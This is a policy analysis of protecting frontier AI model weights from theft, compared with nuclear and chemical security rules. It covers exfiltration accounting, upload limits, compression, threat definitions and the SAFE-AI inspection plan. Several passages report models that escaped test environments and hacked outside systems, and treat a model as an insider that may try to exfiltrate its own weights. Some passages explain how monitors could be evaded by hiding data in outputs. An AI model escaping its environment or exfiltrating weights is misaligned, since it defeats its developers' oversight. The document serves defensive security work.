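Trump and the heads of six companies signed a safety accord on September 29, 2026. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" in the title is the administration's new term for AI. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements and, according to Duball, the government announced no way to enforce it.

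The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it independently, and have a committee of independent board members oversee the results. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the accord at length, and none of the commitments it reports concerns the theft of weights. The accord lists "cybersecurity" with biological and chemical threats among the subjects to monitor, so the word refers to attacks that a model might carry out or assist. The companies also promised that their models would not hack into systems in unintended ways.

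That emphasis is understandable, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had recently disclosed incidents in which models under test got into outside systems or went beyond their test environments. But even a company that controls its model's behavior perfectly can lose the weights to someone who then removes those controls.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the deadlines the companies agreed to in early December. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the commitments remain voluntary.

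The auditors will therefore start work before the companies have to settle the standards, which leaves time to add protection against theft to what the auditors check. A company could easily do this, since it would already be paying an outsider to examine its controls. But each company sets its own standards, so some might not ask their auditors to test the security of their weights.

Trump defended self-policing by arguing that AI models are complex and very hard for outsiders to examine. The shortage of experts is a real problem, as the early years of the chemical program showed, but it is a better reason to train inspectors than to do without them, because the outside auditors the companies have promised to hire will need the same expertise. Checking who can copy a file is also a more familiar task than working out how a model produces its outputs.

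The signatories accepted that turning the four layers into law might eventually make sense. If Congress enacted them unchanged, companies would have a legal duty to monitor and audit their models but still no federal duty to protect the weights from theft.

### Beside the nuclear and chemical rules

The maximum fines roughly indicate how seriously each government treats a failure. A state can fine a large AI developer up to $1 million for a first violation. A chemical site that defied an order under CFATS faced up to $41,093 a day, so its fines could exceed $1 million after 25 days. For a developer that only just qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, while the EU's maximum is at least 3 percent.

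The table compares the main duties, grouping the three states where their rules match. The CFATS column describes the program before it lapsed in 2023.

| | NRC rules | CFATS | EU Act and code | California, New York, Illinois | Executive order and accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Power reactors and holders of nuclear material, by category | Sites classed as high-risk | Providers of models with systemic risk | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Developers that choose to take part |
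| What they must protect | Nuclear material from theft, and reactors from sabotage | Dangerous chemicals from theft, release and sabotage | The model and its physical infrastructure | Unreleased weights | Models shared with the government, under the order |
| Who describes the attacker | The NRC, partly in secret | The site, using types of attack listed by DHS | The company, which must include insiders and non-state outsiders | The company, if it wishes | Nobody |
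| Standard to reach | Defeat the design-basis threat, for reactors and Category I material | 18 performance standards, graded by tier | An "adequate" level of protection | The company's own published practices | None for the developer's own copies |
| Who sees the full plan | The NRC | DHS | The AI Office, for companies that signed the code | Auditors in Illinois; no official automatically | No plan required |
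| Approval in advance | Yes | Yes, except for self-certified plans in tiers 3 and 4 | No | No | No |
| Who checks | NRC inspectors, with mock attacks at reactors and Category I plants | DHS inspectors | The AI Office, through documents and access to the model | Company-paid auditors in Illinois; attorneys general can investigate | Company-paid auditors, under the accord |
| When to report a theft | Within one hour of discovery | Significant incidents, with no fixed deadline in the standard | Within five days, under the code | Only after death, injury or catastrophic harm; then 72 hours, or 15 days in California | No stated duty |
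| Maximum penalty | Fines and loss of the license | $41,093 a day, or an order to stop operating | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and withdrawal of the model | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois | None |

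## How stealing a file differs from stealing a material

If a thief takes a drum of hydrogen peroxide, the owner has one drum fewer, and the police may recover it. Nuclear and chemical security rules assume both of these things. But a thief who copies model weights leaves the original file in place, and the model keeps working as before. The developer therefore needs another way to discover the theft, and has little hope of undoing it.

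### How nuclear sites notice missing material

A nuclear site keeps accounts of its material. The NRC's *Nuclear Material Control and Accounting* gives the basic calculation:

inventory difference = (beginning inventory + additions − removals) − ending inventory

The part in parentheses is the amount that should be on site according to the records. The ending inventory is the amount staff find when they count and measure everything. Suppose a fuel plant starts with 100 kilograms of U-235 in highly enriched uranium, receives 40 and ships 50. It should have 90 kilograms. If staff find only 89.5, the difference is 500 grams, and someone may have stolen it.

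The uranium may also be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements may be slightly off. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality assurance and accounting requirements* generally requires a plant with Category I material to take an inventory at least every six months and calculate the difference within 45 days. For highly enriched uranium, the plant must investigate and report a difference that exceeds both 300 grams of U-235 and three times the standard error, which reflects the combined uncertainty of the measurements. If the standard error were 150 grams, the limit would be 450 grams, and the plant would have to report the missing 500 grams. A thief who took 400 grams might stay under the limit, so plants also monitor containers and processes between inventories.

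Bad records can make a shortfall almost meaningless. Bunn's *Beyond Crises* describes US government reports that listed 2.8 tons of plutonium and 3.2 tons of highly enriched uranium as unaccounted for. Bunn thinks it very likely that none of it was stolen and that the gaps came from waste and overestimates of production, but the accounting was too poor for anyone to be sure. Bunn is more suspicious of NUMEC, a Pennsylvania company whose records in the 1960s suggested that hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium were missing. Bunn thinks the evidence, on balance, indicates that senior managers took it for Israel.

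### What a developer could count instead

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the inventory difference is zero whether or not someone has stolen a copy. A zero difference is therefore no evidence that model weights have not been stolen. The NRC warns that even for uranium, a zero difference does not prove that nobody has stolen anything.

A developer can still count its authorized copies. Nuclear rules treat a sealed container as an "item", and a site that holds only items should have no inventory difference, because staff can count them. A developer could likewise scan its machines and compare the copies it finds with a register. An unlisted copy on an engineer's computer would be a warning sign, but the scan cannot find a copy on the thief's computer.

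Access logs show who opened the file and how much of it they read. If an approved job needed to load the weights once and the log shows three loads, someone has to explain the other two. A thief with administrator rights might erase the evidence. Nuclear rules deal with a similar danger by keeping accounting independent of production and dividing the work so that one group checks another. They also provide for seals that show whether anyone has opened a container, a practice the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Provisions* call "tamper-safing". A developer could send its logs to a separate system that the people who run the servers cannot alter.

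The closest equivalent to the nuclear calculation is to compare all the data leaving a data center with the traffic that can be accounted for. Suppose a data center sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, and answers to customers and other approved traffic account for 990. The unexplained 10 gigabytes a day would be enough to copy a two-terabyte file out of the data center in 200 days.

That balance fails if a thief who controls a server hides pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check for this. A separate, trusted computer reruns the model on the same request with the same random numbers and tests whether the model would have produced that answer. Honest runs differ slightly because of rounding in the hardware, so a thief can still hide a little data in the answers.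 With an open model of 30 billion parameters, the check limited this hidden data to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic. The paper estimates that stealing a one-terabyte model from servers that send out 1,000 gigabytes a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The check works only if the thief has not also taken over the trusted computer.

### Limiting outgoing data

The limit on outgoing data in RAND's SL4 gives the security team time to respond to an alarm, as a vault door does at a nuclear site.

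A two-terabyte file takes about 4.4 hours to send at one gigabit per second, so a thief could finish overnight. At ten megabits per second it takes about 18.5 days, which would give a security team a reasonable chance of noticing.

In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had set "preliminary" limits of this kind, among more than 100 security controls. It hoped eventually to make the limits so low that even a thief who had broken deep into its systems would struggle to get the weights out unnoticed. To set the limits, the company also had to learn how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect other problems.

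A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a thief willing to repair the model afterwards could shrink the weights by 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality, although the paper's main experiments used small open models. At ten megabits per second, 16-fold compression would cut the transfer from 18.5 days to about 28 hours. Hundredfold compression would cut it to 4.4 hours, the time the uncompressed weights would have taken before the developer lowered the limit.

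The shorter transfer also gives the developer fewer chances to catch the thief. If the security team had a 10 percent chance of detecting the theft each day (an invented figure), the thief would have a 14 percent chance of completing an 18.5-day transfer unnoticed, but an 89 percent chance of completing a 28-hour transfer unnoticed.

The developer can lower the limit further only until it interferes with service to customers. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* cites an old statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. At roughly six bytes a word, that is 600 gigabytes a day, or about 56 megabits per second. A thief who could use all of that capacity would need a little over three days to take two terabytes. Traffic is surely much heavier now, and images and video need far more data than text.

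Defenders can use compression too. In a post, Redwood Research suggests putting a weaker model, one that would do little harm if stolen, outside the protected area. The strong model inside would send only the information needed to correct the weaker model's predictions, and the outer system would reconstruct the full answer. In the post's example, a 100-terabyte model writes a short book for every person on Earth. If each token took 0.1 bits to send, the books would come to about 10 terabytes, so a thief who captured every outgoing bit would have only a tenth of the file. But the post's experiment suggested that reaching 0.1 bits would take further measures. At one bit per token, the books would come to about 100 terabytes, the same size as the model.

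The post, written by a self-described non-expert in security, gives about a 25 percent chance that such limits could cheaply force thieves to turn to physical theft, and about a 60 percent chance that they would at least be a useful line of defense. The limits work less well for smaller, cheaper models, which produce far more text relative to their size.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) makes the idea look more practical. The researchers had a model rewrite its answers concisely, then compressed them to about 3 percent of the original size. That would cut the 600 gigabytes a day to 18, so stealing two terabytes would take about 111 days instead of three. If the thief compressed the weights 16-fold, the theft would take about a week.

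In one of the paper's methods, a small model outside the protected area asks a large model inside it ten yes-or-no questions about a problem, and only the ten answers leave the area. On problems where the small model had failed and the large one had succeeded, this corrected between 7 and 72 percent of the wrong answers, depending on the test. But the small model often did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so much of the gain came from the extra reasoning. For now, shortening the large model's written answers is a more dependable way to reduce the data that leaves.

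A limit on network traffic does not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. NRC accounting rules put items weighing 50 kilograms or more in a separate category because one person cannot carry them off inconspicuously, but a two-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) calls copying a file of model weights "trivial" for someone with unthrottled access, so the developer also has to search people as they leave and control who can connect a drive.

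### What happens after a theft

Police have recovered stolen bomb material several times. Bunn lists 18 thefts and losses of highly enriched uranium or plutonium that governments confirmed to the IAEA between 1993 and 2007. In the largest case, police found almost three kilograms of highly enriched uranium when they arrested the thief in St. Petersburg in 1994. None of the 18 cases reached the five kilograms of U-235 that define Category I.

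The list cannot show how much the police missed. The Center for Public Integrity describes three seizures of identically packaged uranium, in Bulgaria, France and Moldova, between 1999 and 2011. Each time the sellers claimed to have more, but nobody has proved that they did. Still, nobody can put seized uranium in a bomb, and a thief who sells uranium no longer has it.

A thief who sells model weights can keep a copy, and so can every buyer. If the police seize a server with the file on it, they cannot know whether it held the last copy. Brown and colleagues consider a hidden mark in the weights a cheap and effective defense. Such a mark could help prove where a copy came from and might lead investigators to the thief, but it would not stop anyone from using the model.

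A developer can disable its own model for every customer, but it cannot disable a stolen copy. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a June 2026 letter that required a license to export two of Anthropic's models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide.

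The need for computing power limits some thieves more than others. Someone planning a single attack may need only enough to answer one user's questions. Large-scale use, such as running thousands of copies to do research, takes many more chips, so controls on chips can limit the damage after a theft even when nobody can find the file.

A stolen model also loses value over time, at a rate that depends on its use. If better techniques keep halving the computing power needed for a given performance every eight months, a rival could train an equally good model two years later with one-eighth of the computing power. A company that stole weights to compete would therefore have to use them quickly. A terrorist would have less reason to hurry, because a model that can explain how to make a weapon today could still do so in two years. The model's value for hacking would fall faster than its value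 for making weapons, as software makers fixed the flaws it could find.

If a determined state will get the weights sooner or later, one could argue that governments should spend less on preventing theft and instead prepare for misuse by fixing software, watching for disease outbreaks and controlling chips. Those measures also help against misuse of models that were not stolen.

Because no one can reverse a theft, almost all of the protection specific to a model has to come before the theft. A developer also needs to protect a model for only a limited time. If the chance of theft were 10 percent a year (an invented figure), a model would have an 81 percent chance of staying safe for two years but only a 12 percent chance for 20. Plutonium remains dangerous for far longer than 20 years. Strong protection therefore makes most sense for the newest and most dangerous models, and a regulator could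 relax it once equally capable models were widely available.

### Ways around the file

A rival can copy some of a model's ability without obtaining the weights. In distillation, it collects a large number of the model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese developer DeepSeek did this with OpenAI's o1 model to build R1, according to AI Frontiers. Distilled copies usually perform significantly worse than the original, as Brown and colleagues note, but they may still be useful. Limits on outgoing data do not prevent distillation, because the developer sends the answers to customers intentionally. The developer has to look for customers who collect unusually large numbers of answers.

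A hacker could also run the model on the developer's own servers and switch off the monitoring. Redwood Research considers this much less harmful than losing the weights, presumably because the developer can end it once someone notices.

RAND has separate security levels for research ideas, which lack what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a "size defense". But weights can reveal some of the techniques that produced them, so protecting the weights also protects part of the research.

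Strict security may delay access to a model's capabilities by only a few months if another developer then lawfully publishes the weights of a comparable model for anyone to download. On this view, a government that makes developers spend heavily on guarding their weights is mainly protecting the developers' profits.

A lead of some months can still be valuable. If a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, its developer can let software makers use it to repair their products before criminals have anything similar. Slowing a theft is also more useful when the lead is short. If a comparable open model would be released after nine months, a thief who needed 200 days to take the weights would gain only about 70 days.

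The most dangerous models may also never have an open equivalent, because a developer may decide not to publish a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or a government may forbid its release. Poor security can also shorten a closed model's lead over open ones, because a thief may post the stolen weights online or use them to improve an open model. The objection is therefore weak for a model far ahead of the best open ones, although it is sound once they have matched it.

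### What is easier about protecting weights

A regulator would watch only a handful of frontier developers, rather than the thousands of sites in the chemical program. Each developer may keep copies in several data centers, but it can use the same equipment and rules in all of them.

AI developers can also keep the weights in the data center, because customers usually need only the model's answers. A water company, by contrast, needs the chlorine it buys, so the distributor has to deliver it by truck. Companies and governments make about 20 million shipments of nuclear and other radioactive material a year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). When a developer does move weights between sites, it can encrypt the file and send the key separately, so that a thief who intercepts only the file cannot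 use it.

This advantage shrinks when a customer runs the model on its own premises, one of the settings in which RAND has studied protecting weights. A bank or an army might want this to keep its data on site. But the developer then has to give the customer a copy of the weights, which creates another place to steal them from. A law that covers only developers would leave that copy unprotected unless it made developers require equivalent security from their customers.

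## Setting a design-basis threat for model weights

An inspector cannot judge whether a developer protects its weights well enough until someone decides which thieves the developer must be able to stop. The EU's code leaves that decision to each developer, and the American state laws do not require a developer to name any attacker. A government could instead make that decision itself by writing a design-basis threat for weights, as the NRC did for nuclear sites in 10 CFR 73.1.

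### What changes when the government defines the attacker

Under a binding definition of the threat, developers could no longer leave out the attackers they find hardest to stop. Anthropic's safeguards currently don't cover sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several unknown software flaws. If the definition included these attackers, Anthropic would have to defend against them or stop holding the kinds of models it covered.

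A mandated design-basis threat would require competing AI companies to protect their model weights against the same threat. Mitch and colleagues argue that common requirements give companies less competitive reason to skimp on security, provided each company trusts that its rivals face the same rules.

The government also knows more about foreign spies than any company does. One industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that officials share too much technical detail about attacks, which companies can often get themselves, and too few broad assessments that would help executives decide how much to spend. A design-basis threat would be such an assessment.

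In return, the government would have to decide who deals with attackers stronger than the ones it described. Nobody clearly has that job now.

### An illustrative definition

The definition below is an illustration written for this report, and its numbers are invented. It covers one tier of models, those that in government tests give substantial help with major cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction and that are clearly more capable than any open-weight model.

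| Part of the threat | What the developer must be ready for |
|---|---|
| Outside attackers | Up to 100 full-time specialists with $10 million, working against this one developer for up to 12 months |
| Tools | Several software flaws that the software's makers don't know about, and AI models as capable as the best on public sale, without their safeguards |
| Insiders | Two employees or contractors working together, one of whom may administer the systems that hold the weights; neither is a senior executive or the head of security |
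| The model itself | Every running copy may try to get the weights out or help someone else do it |
| Suppliers | One supplier that delivers a corrupted software update or tampered network equipment |
| Physical entry | Three people who get into an office or data center by stealth or deception, to plant a device or carry out a drive |
| Combination | All of these in a single operation |
| Left to the government | Armed assault, chips altered at the factory, recruitment of senior executives, and operations with far more people or time |

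The developer would meet the standard if it could stop this attacker from getting a usable copy of the weights.

The attacker corresponds roughly to RAND's class OC4, the standard operations of capable intelligence services. AI Frontiers describes the next class up, which SL5 is meant to stop, as organizations of more than 1,000 people, some of whom might spend years recruiting staff at every level while others tamper with hardware and study a building's electromagnetic emissions. Defining the threat at that level would require security that RAND thought nobody could achieve in 2024, while defining it at OC3 would leave out most intelligence services. Mitch and colleagues chose a similar level in their sketch of a regulator, whose performance standards for the most powerful models aim for SL3 to SL4.

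Several rows are based on things that have already happened. According to Constantin, Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more of them. It also warned that state-backed actors might pressure employees after they joined. Constantin also mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room. OpenAI now closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and even senior vice-presidents at Meta need permission to visit its Superintelligence Lab's building.

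The exact numbers in the threat would greatly affect which defenses a developer needs. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the National Security Agency began to require two authorized people to sign off on high-risk tasks. That rule stops a lone insider, but two insiders with signing authority can defeat it. A developer facing the illustrative threat would need a third approver, or would have to ensure that no two people on the same team could approve a copy.

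How long the attackers have matters just as much. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes and a thief can compress them 16-fold, the low end of the estimate by Brown and colleagues. The thief then needs to take out 125 gigabytes. To make the theft take more than a year, the developer would have to keep unexplained outgoing data below about 340 megabytes a day. If the threat definition gave the attackers only one month, the limit would rise to about 4 gigabytes a day. At hundredfold compression, the one-year limit would fall to about 55 megabytes a day.

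### The model as an insider

In July 2026, OpenAI said that models it was testing had left their test environment and hacked another company (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment*, 2026). The model a developer is protecting may therefore itself act as an insider.

Counting insiders makes sense for people because each new recruit might refuse or report the plot. It makes much less sense for copies of a model, since a developer may run thousands at once, and if one would help a thief, the others may too. The illustration therefore treats every copy as a possible accomplice.

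A background check doesn't work on a model, so the developer has to limit what the model can access. For example, if the model writes code for the system that guards the weights, something other than that model should approve it. These limits require more human labor as developers hand over more of their work to models, because people have to do whatever the models aren't permitted to do.

### Why hostile states are the hardest part

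Nuclear law leaves defense against hostile states largely to the government, most explicitly in 10 CFR 50.13, because the armed forces might be able to shoot down a missile and a power company cannot.

Only half of that reasoning applies to model weights. A developer may well be unable to stop a top-priority operation by a foreign intelligence service, but the government is badly placed to stop it too. An air force can intercept a plane without entering the power plant, whereas a spy copies files inside the developer's own network, where the government normally has no staff or sensors. If the law excused developers from defending against states, there might be nobody able to catch the spy.

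The NRC defines attackers by what they can do, regardless of who sponsors them, and doing the same for model weights would help. Under the illustrative definition, a developer would have to stop a team of 100 specialists whether or not a foreign government paid them. But the developer would still need to know how such teams work, and someone would still have to defend against larger ones.

### If the company defends alone

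The government could define the threat and leave developers to defend against it with their own money and staff. This is the simplest arrangement and keeps officials out of private networks.

A legal duty would correct developers' incentive to underspend on security, but it would not let them read classified reports on foreign spies or check job applicants against secret records. ARI, an AI policy group, argues that some weaknesses span several companies, so no company can defend against them alone.

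Another problem is that secure data centers and protected supply chains take years to build, while models improve in months (War on the Rocks, 2025). A small developer might be unable to build them at all, and would then have to sell its model to a larger company or stop training models that need this protection.

### If the government shares the defense

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. They address their eight proposals to the president. Presidential action would be quicker than passing a new law, though a later president could usually reverse it.

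Mitch and colleagues set out what sharing the defense could involve:

- **Intelligence:** The government would raise the priority of collecting intelligence on threats to AI developers. It would give some employees security clearances, or send developers declassified summaries known as "tearlines". One agency would act as the main contact, because developers find the present number of contacts confusing.
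- **Staff vetting:** Developers would get help with screening employees, as transport companies already do.
- **Attack testing:** Teams from agencies such as the NSA would try to break in, using methods they had learned from classified reports.

*Beyond Corporate Promises*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, also recommends sharing intelligence and security expertise. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants government specialists to share better techniques for auditing code, because a leading developer's software can have billions of lines.

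Mitch and colleagues warn that a security team can receive more information than it can process, and may then miss an important warning. Government platforms for sharing threat information have often gone largely unused.

The chemical program's watchlist checks cost about a dollar a person, but they would not find a spy with a clean record. A full government background check is more thorough but can take months or even years. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of top AI researchers come from China, and investigators might be unable to complete checks on many of them. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue that US developers can keep recruiting the world's best researchers if vetting depends on risk. For example, developers could reserve the slowest checks for the few people who can access the weights.

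Lack of trust may be the biggest difficulty. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) thinks that government and industry have little trust left in each other after the June export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models, and calls for a permanent center where they would share information about AI threats. A developer might reasonably hesitate to show its weak points to a government that had recently shut down its products.

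Mitch and colleagues rate voluntary cooperation alone as providing low security, because developers can decline it. They rate mandatory standards enforced by the government as providing high security, though these would also burden the industry most. A government can use both approaches, since a developer legally required to stop foreign spies has more reason to accept the government's help.

### If the most dangerous models move to government-grade facilities

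Some models might need the kind of building where the US government handles its most secret material. AI Frontiers describes thick concrete walls, armed guards, computers with no outside connection, and zones where nobody may carry a phone or a fitness tracker. Either the developer or the government could own the building. Frontier developers already work with the Energy Department's national laboratories, and CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* finds that such close collaboration makes intellectual property harder to steal.

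A developer could not sell access to a model kept in a sealed building. RAND's Sella Nevo told AI Frontiers that there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its weights. The arrangement therefore suits models that are not yet on sale. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that theft of these internal models would do the most damage to the United States. But developers use these models in their own work and would lose some of that benefit by sealing them off.

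Recruitment would suffer as well. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would sooner join a startup than move to rural North Dakota. Nevo replied that SL5 does not require a whole company to work in a sealed building, because most employees never need to read the full weights. That makes the plan more practical, but the few people it would isolate may be among the hardest to replace.

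Government control would not make a site secure by itself, as the break-in at Y-12, a government site, showed. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, found severe weaknesses, including in supply chains, that would need fixing whether or not the government ran its own AI project.

Mitch and colleagues describe a related option in which the government sets security levels for the models its own agencies use. In their example, a model that handles secret intelligence would need the equivalent of SL5. If RAND's 2024 judgment still holds, no model could qualify yet.

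### A possible division of work

For most models in the illustrative tier, sharing the defense looks like the best of these arrangements. Developers control the networks and the government has the intelligence, so neither can do the job well alone. Sealed facilities make more sense for the few models too dangerous to sell, and for others in the months before release. The division below is also the author's illustration:

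| Task | Developer | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the attacker | Comments on a draft | Decides |
| Intelligence | Reports attempted break-ins | Warns of planned attacks and new methods |
| Staff | Limits access and watches for unusual behavior | Checks names against classified records |
| Suppliers | Audits code and equipment | Warns about compromised suppliers |
| Attackers within the definition | Stops them | Helps and inspects |
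| Attackers beyond the definition | Slows them down and raises the alarm | Deters, disrupts and prosecutes them |

The developer still has responsibilities in the last row. Its ordinary defenses slow down a stronger spy, whereas a reactor's owner cannot usefully slow down an airliner. The developer also has to notice the attack, because the government cannot act otherwise.

### What should trigger the duty

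A regulator could apply the definition to every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, as Mitch and colleagues do in their sketch. Below their top tier, models trained with 10^23 to 10^26 operations would need only basic controls, and developers of smaller models could certify themselves.

Computing power is easy to measure, and developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. But it becomes a worse guide to danger as techniques improve. If the computing power needed keeps halving every eight months, then within two years a model as dangerous as one that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take well below that number.

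Testing what a model can do addresses the real concern more directly. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies set hazard levels for AI, with matching safeguards, modeled on the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

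A nuclear inspector can weigh plutonium, but officials may disagree about what an AI model's test results mean. Hersman cites a 2025 benchmark on which leading models outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, but points out that it measured knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. A developer that must pay for extra security whenever it finds a dangerous ability has less reason to look hard for one, so the government should run the tests itself or choose who does.

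Tests also come late, since a thief may take a finished model's weights before anyone can test it. A sensible rule would consider both the size of the training run and the test results. A developer planning a very large run would have to prepare a security plan and provisional protection before it started, and tests during and after training would then raise or lower the level of protection required. A smaller model that did worryingly well in tests would also need stronger protection.

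### Who may read the definition

A government could not safely publish the illustrative table as it stands. If spies knew that developers had to defend against two insiders, they would try to recruit three. The NRC's solution would work here. The government would publish the types of attack, so that outsiders could argue about what is missing, but keep the numbers secret.

The secret part of a design-basis threat would be harder to use at an AI developer than at a reactor. Changing how a model runs can involve many engineers, some of them foreign citizens who cannot easily get clearances. Mitch and colleagues note that people with clearances can see more information, but they cannot share it freely within the company and need special rooms to read it. A small cleared team could turn the threat into working rules for everyone else. For example, an engineer can enforce a limit of 340 megabytes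 a day without knowing how many attackers the government assumed.

The government's recent record on openness is poor. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that officials and companies were working on secret safety measures and that lawmakers criticized the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. A White House official said that the framework for reviewing new models was finished by August 1, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, an opinion piece on Representative Ted Lieu's website. In October, Conner still listed who had access to the framework as an open question.

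At a minimum, the relevant congressional committees and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) should be able to read the full definition of the design-basis threat. In 2006, the GAO could fault the NRC's handling of its own design-basis threat only because GAO auditors were allowed to see how the agency had arrived at it.

### How often to revise it

A fixed definition of the threat goes out of date quickly because attackers can use AI too. A team of 100 with good AI models may be able to do what once took several hundred people. Hersman expects models to keep passing danger thresholds faster than institutions adapt.

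Some of the wording can stay current without revision. The illustration refers to "AI models as capable as the best on public sale", so the assumed attacker becomes more capable whenever a company releases a better model. The numbers of people and insiders would still need review. Every six months seems reasonable, with an extra review after a serious theft or a sudden jump in what models can do.

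Developers could not rebuild their data centers that often. If a secure building took three years to finish, the government would revise the definition six times before it opened. Requirements for buildings and hardware should therefore be based on the attackers expected several years ahead, while those for software and staff could follow the latest review. Revisions should also sometimes lower the requirements, for instance when open models catch up with a protected one.

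### The case against

Defending against an intelligence service is expensive, and whether it is worth the money depends on how much harm a theft would do. Suppose, with invented figures, that meeting the illustrative threat cost a developer an extra $500 million a year and cut the yearly chance of theft from 20 percent to 5 percent. The spending would be worthwhile only if a theft would cause more than about $3.3 billion of harm ($500 million ÷ 0.15). Someone who expects stolen models to help with major attacks will think a theft would easily cause that much harm, but someone who expects open models to catch up within months may disagree.

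The loss from slower research is harder to measure in dollars. Extra approvals and isolated machines make every experiment on the weights take longer, and developers in other countries may not face the same rules. This is a serious objection to these measures if the delay is long. It is weaker if the main foreign rivals are also the most likely thieves, because a rival that steals the weights catches up at once.

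A fixed threat definition also encourages developers to do only the minimum, as prescriptive rules do. A company that has prepared for two insiders has no legal reason to prepare for three, even if guarding against a third would cost little. Its executives may also believe that meeting the definition makes the weights safe, although its numbers are partly guesses.

Developers can already do only the minimum, however, and they currently set that minimum themselves. A regulator could also reduce the problem by requiring each security plan to identify the weakest attacker beyond the defined threat who would probably succeed, and to estimate the cost of stopping that attacker. The developer would not have to pay for the improvement, but the regulator would learn which improvements were cheap enough to require at the next revision.

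## Inspecting and testing the security of AI developers

Once a government has decided which thieves a developer must stop, it has to find out whether the developer's defenses would stop them. The RAND study by Mitch and colleagues contains a detailed plan for this. Under several proposals from late 2026, outsiders would also examine developers, though mostly to look for dangerous model behavior.

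### What weakened earlier regimes

Mitch and colleagues compared eight sets of American security rules (they give the number as seven but list eight). The rules cover reactors, chemical sites, the power grid, payment cards, patient records, cloud services sold to federal agencies, and defense contractors that hold classified or other sensitive information. They also held 17 interviews in early 2025 with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

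They concluded that a regime needs a capable overseer, clear requirements, reliable checks, and consequences for companies that fail. Where one of these was weak, companies left more gaps in their security:

- An industry body ran voluntary standards for the power grid for years, and some companies did not fully follow them. In 2005 Congress gave the body power to penalize violators.
- The program that approves cloud services worked so slowly that some federal agencies used services it had not approved.
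- Some of the scanning tools that check payment card security missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

The payment card case is a warning for AI because outsiders did check those companies, but too poorly to find the problems.

### SAFE-AI, step by step

RAND's plan for mandatory standards is called SAFE-AI. Congress would create it by law and turn an office in the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), into a regulator. CAISI now evaluates models that developers submit voluntarily. Under SAFE-AI, a developer training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations would go through these steps:

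| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Registration | The developer reports the type of model, the estimated number of operations and the source of the computing power |
| Tier | The model goes into the top tier because it exceeds 10^26 operations |
| Vulnerability assessment | The developer looks for weaknesses in its systems, infrastructure, staffing and suppliers |
| Security plan | The developer explains how it will meet the fixed controls and the performance standards |
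| Approval and inspection | The regulator reviews the plan, visits sites, interviews engineers and executives, and compares the plan with actual practice |
| Attack test | A team from the NSA or CISA tries to break in, and the regulator gets the results |
| Routine reports | The developer reports serious incidents within 72 hours and lesser ones every quarter |
| Repairs | The developer fixes critical failures within, for example, 30 days and moderate ones within 90, with monthly progress meetings |
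| Penalties | The regulator fines a developer that does not make the repairs, and can halt its training or deployment of models |

A five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would set the thresholds for the tiers. A developer's tier would depend on its own estimate of its computing power, but the regulator could check that estimate against the records of its chip suppliers. A similar check would have exposed the fertilizer depot in West, Texas.

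The 72-hour rule covers unauthorized access and data exfiltration even if nobody has been hurt, so it would apply to thefts that the three state laws miss. The quarterly reports would include failed break-ins and how long the developer took to detect and respond to incidents, which would help the regulator decide where to send inspectors first. Employees could also report violations confidentially.

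On top of the initial $10 million fine for a systemic failure, the regulator might add $5 million a day until the developer fixes it, so a developer that took 30 days would owe $160 million.

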